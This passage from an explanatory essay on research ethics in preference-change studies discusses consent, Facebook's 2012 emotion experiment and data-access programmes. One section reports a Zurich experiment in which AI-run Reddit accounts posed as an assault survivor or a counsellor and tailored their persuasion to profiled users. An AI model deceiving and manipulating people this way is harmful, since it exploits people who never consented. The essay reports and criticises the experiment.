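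Some researchers have avoided the problem. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial with an open model, and Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked X feeds with a browser extension. Users can also download their own records and donate them to researchers. But people who install an extension or donate their conversations may differ from other users, and the conversations may contain private information about friends who never agreed to take part.

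### What consent requires

In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer emotionally positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Kanwal and Tran cite the experiment as evidence that changing a feed can shift the emotions people express across a whole population.

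Nobody had asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although the policy in force that January did not mention research. Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern that users had not given consent or had a chance to opt out.

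The Reddit experiment involved more deception. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments from AI-run accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. On some accounts, the AI posed as a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. In one version, the researchers used another model to guess users' age, gender and politics from their old posts so that the AI could tailor its arguments. In their instructions to that model, they falsely stated that the users had consented.

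The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators and Reddit protested, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The forum's users had agreed to let strangers try to persuade them, but not to take part in an experiment or to read life stories invented by software.

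Informed consent normally means that people know they are in a study, understand what could happen to them, and can refuse or leave without penalty. Ethics boards sometimes waive it if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical. Preference research may also change the judgement that participants would use to approve of the experiment, so the fact that they approve of it afterwards cannot replace their consent before it starts.

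Researchers can ask for consent without revealing what they are testing. They can tell volunteers to expect daily conversations with an AI whose manner will vary, and warn that some people may become attached to it or want different things afterwards. They can explain the details at the end, let people withdraw their data, and check on them some months later. Volunteers may also need support when the study ends, since many participants in the relationship-seeking trial were sad to lose the AI.

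Franklin and colleagues think that companies' own behavioural experiments should follow ethical and legal protocols too. A university may need approval and consent to test a change that a company could release as an ordinary product update. Facebook was criticised partly because it published its results, so other companies may have learned to run similar experiments without publishing them. Rules that applied equally to unpublished experiments would remove the advantage of not publishing.

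### What researchers have built since 2022

No university department, journal or large funding programme appears to have adopted the name Preference Science, but some of its ideas have spread. Hal Ashton, one of the four people who proposed it, worked with Micah Carroll on a definition of manipulation by AI. Carroll and colleagues' study of changing reward functions draws on philosophers' work on changing selves, and they thank Ammann and Pettigrew for conversations that helped shape it. Kanwal and Tran take their use of meta-preferences from the 2022 proposal.

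Companies and academics have also run large studies together, such as the 28-day ChatGPT trial and Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the Meta project's independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta decided which data and experiments were possible.

Researchers have made slower progress on shared data. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and others released PRISM, a dataset that links survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to their ratings of replies from 21 language models in real conversations. It does not follow the same people for months. Public logs from recommender systems contain far more behaviour but rarely include surveys. To study lasting preference change, researchers would need both survey answers and behaviour logs for the same people, beginning before they first used the system.

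Other groups help researchers obtain company data. GESIS advises applicants under Article 40 and has been preparing a public monitor of companies' data catalogues. The Weizenbaum Institute's DSA 40 Collaboratory tracks what happens to applications. Once regulators begin to approve requests, these services could help a psychologist or philosopher who has never requested data from a technology company.
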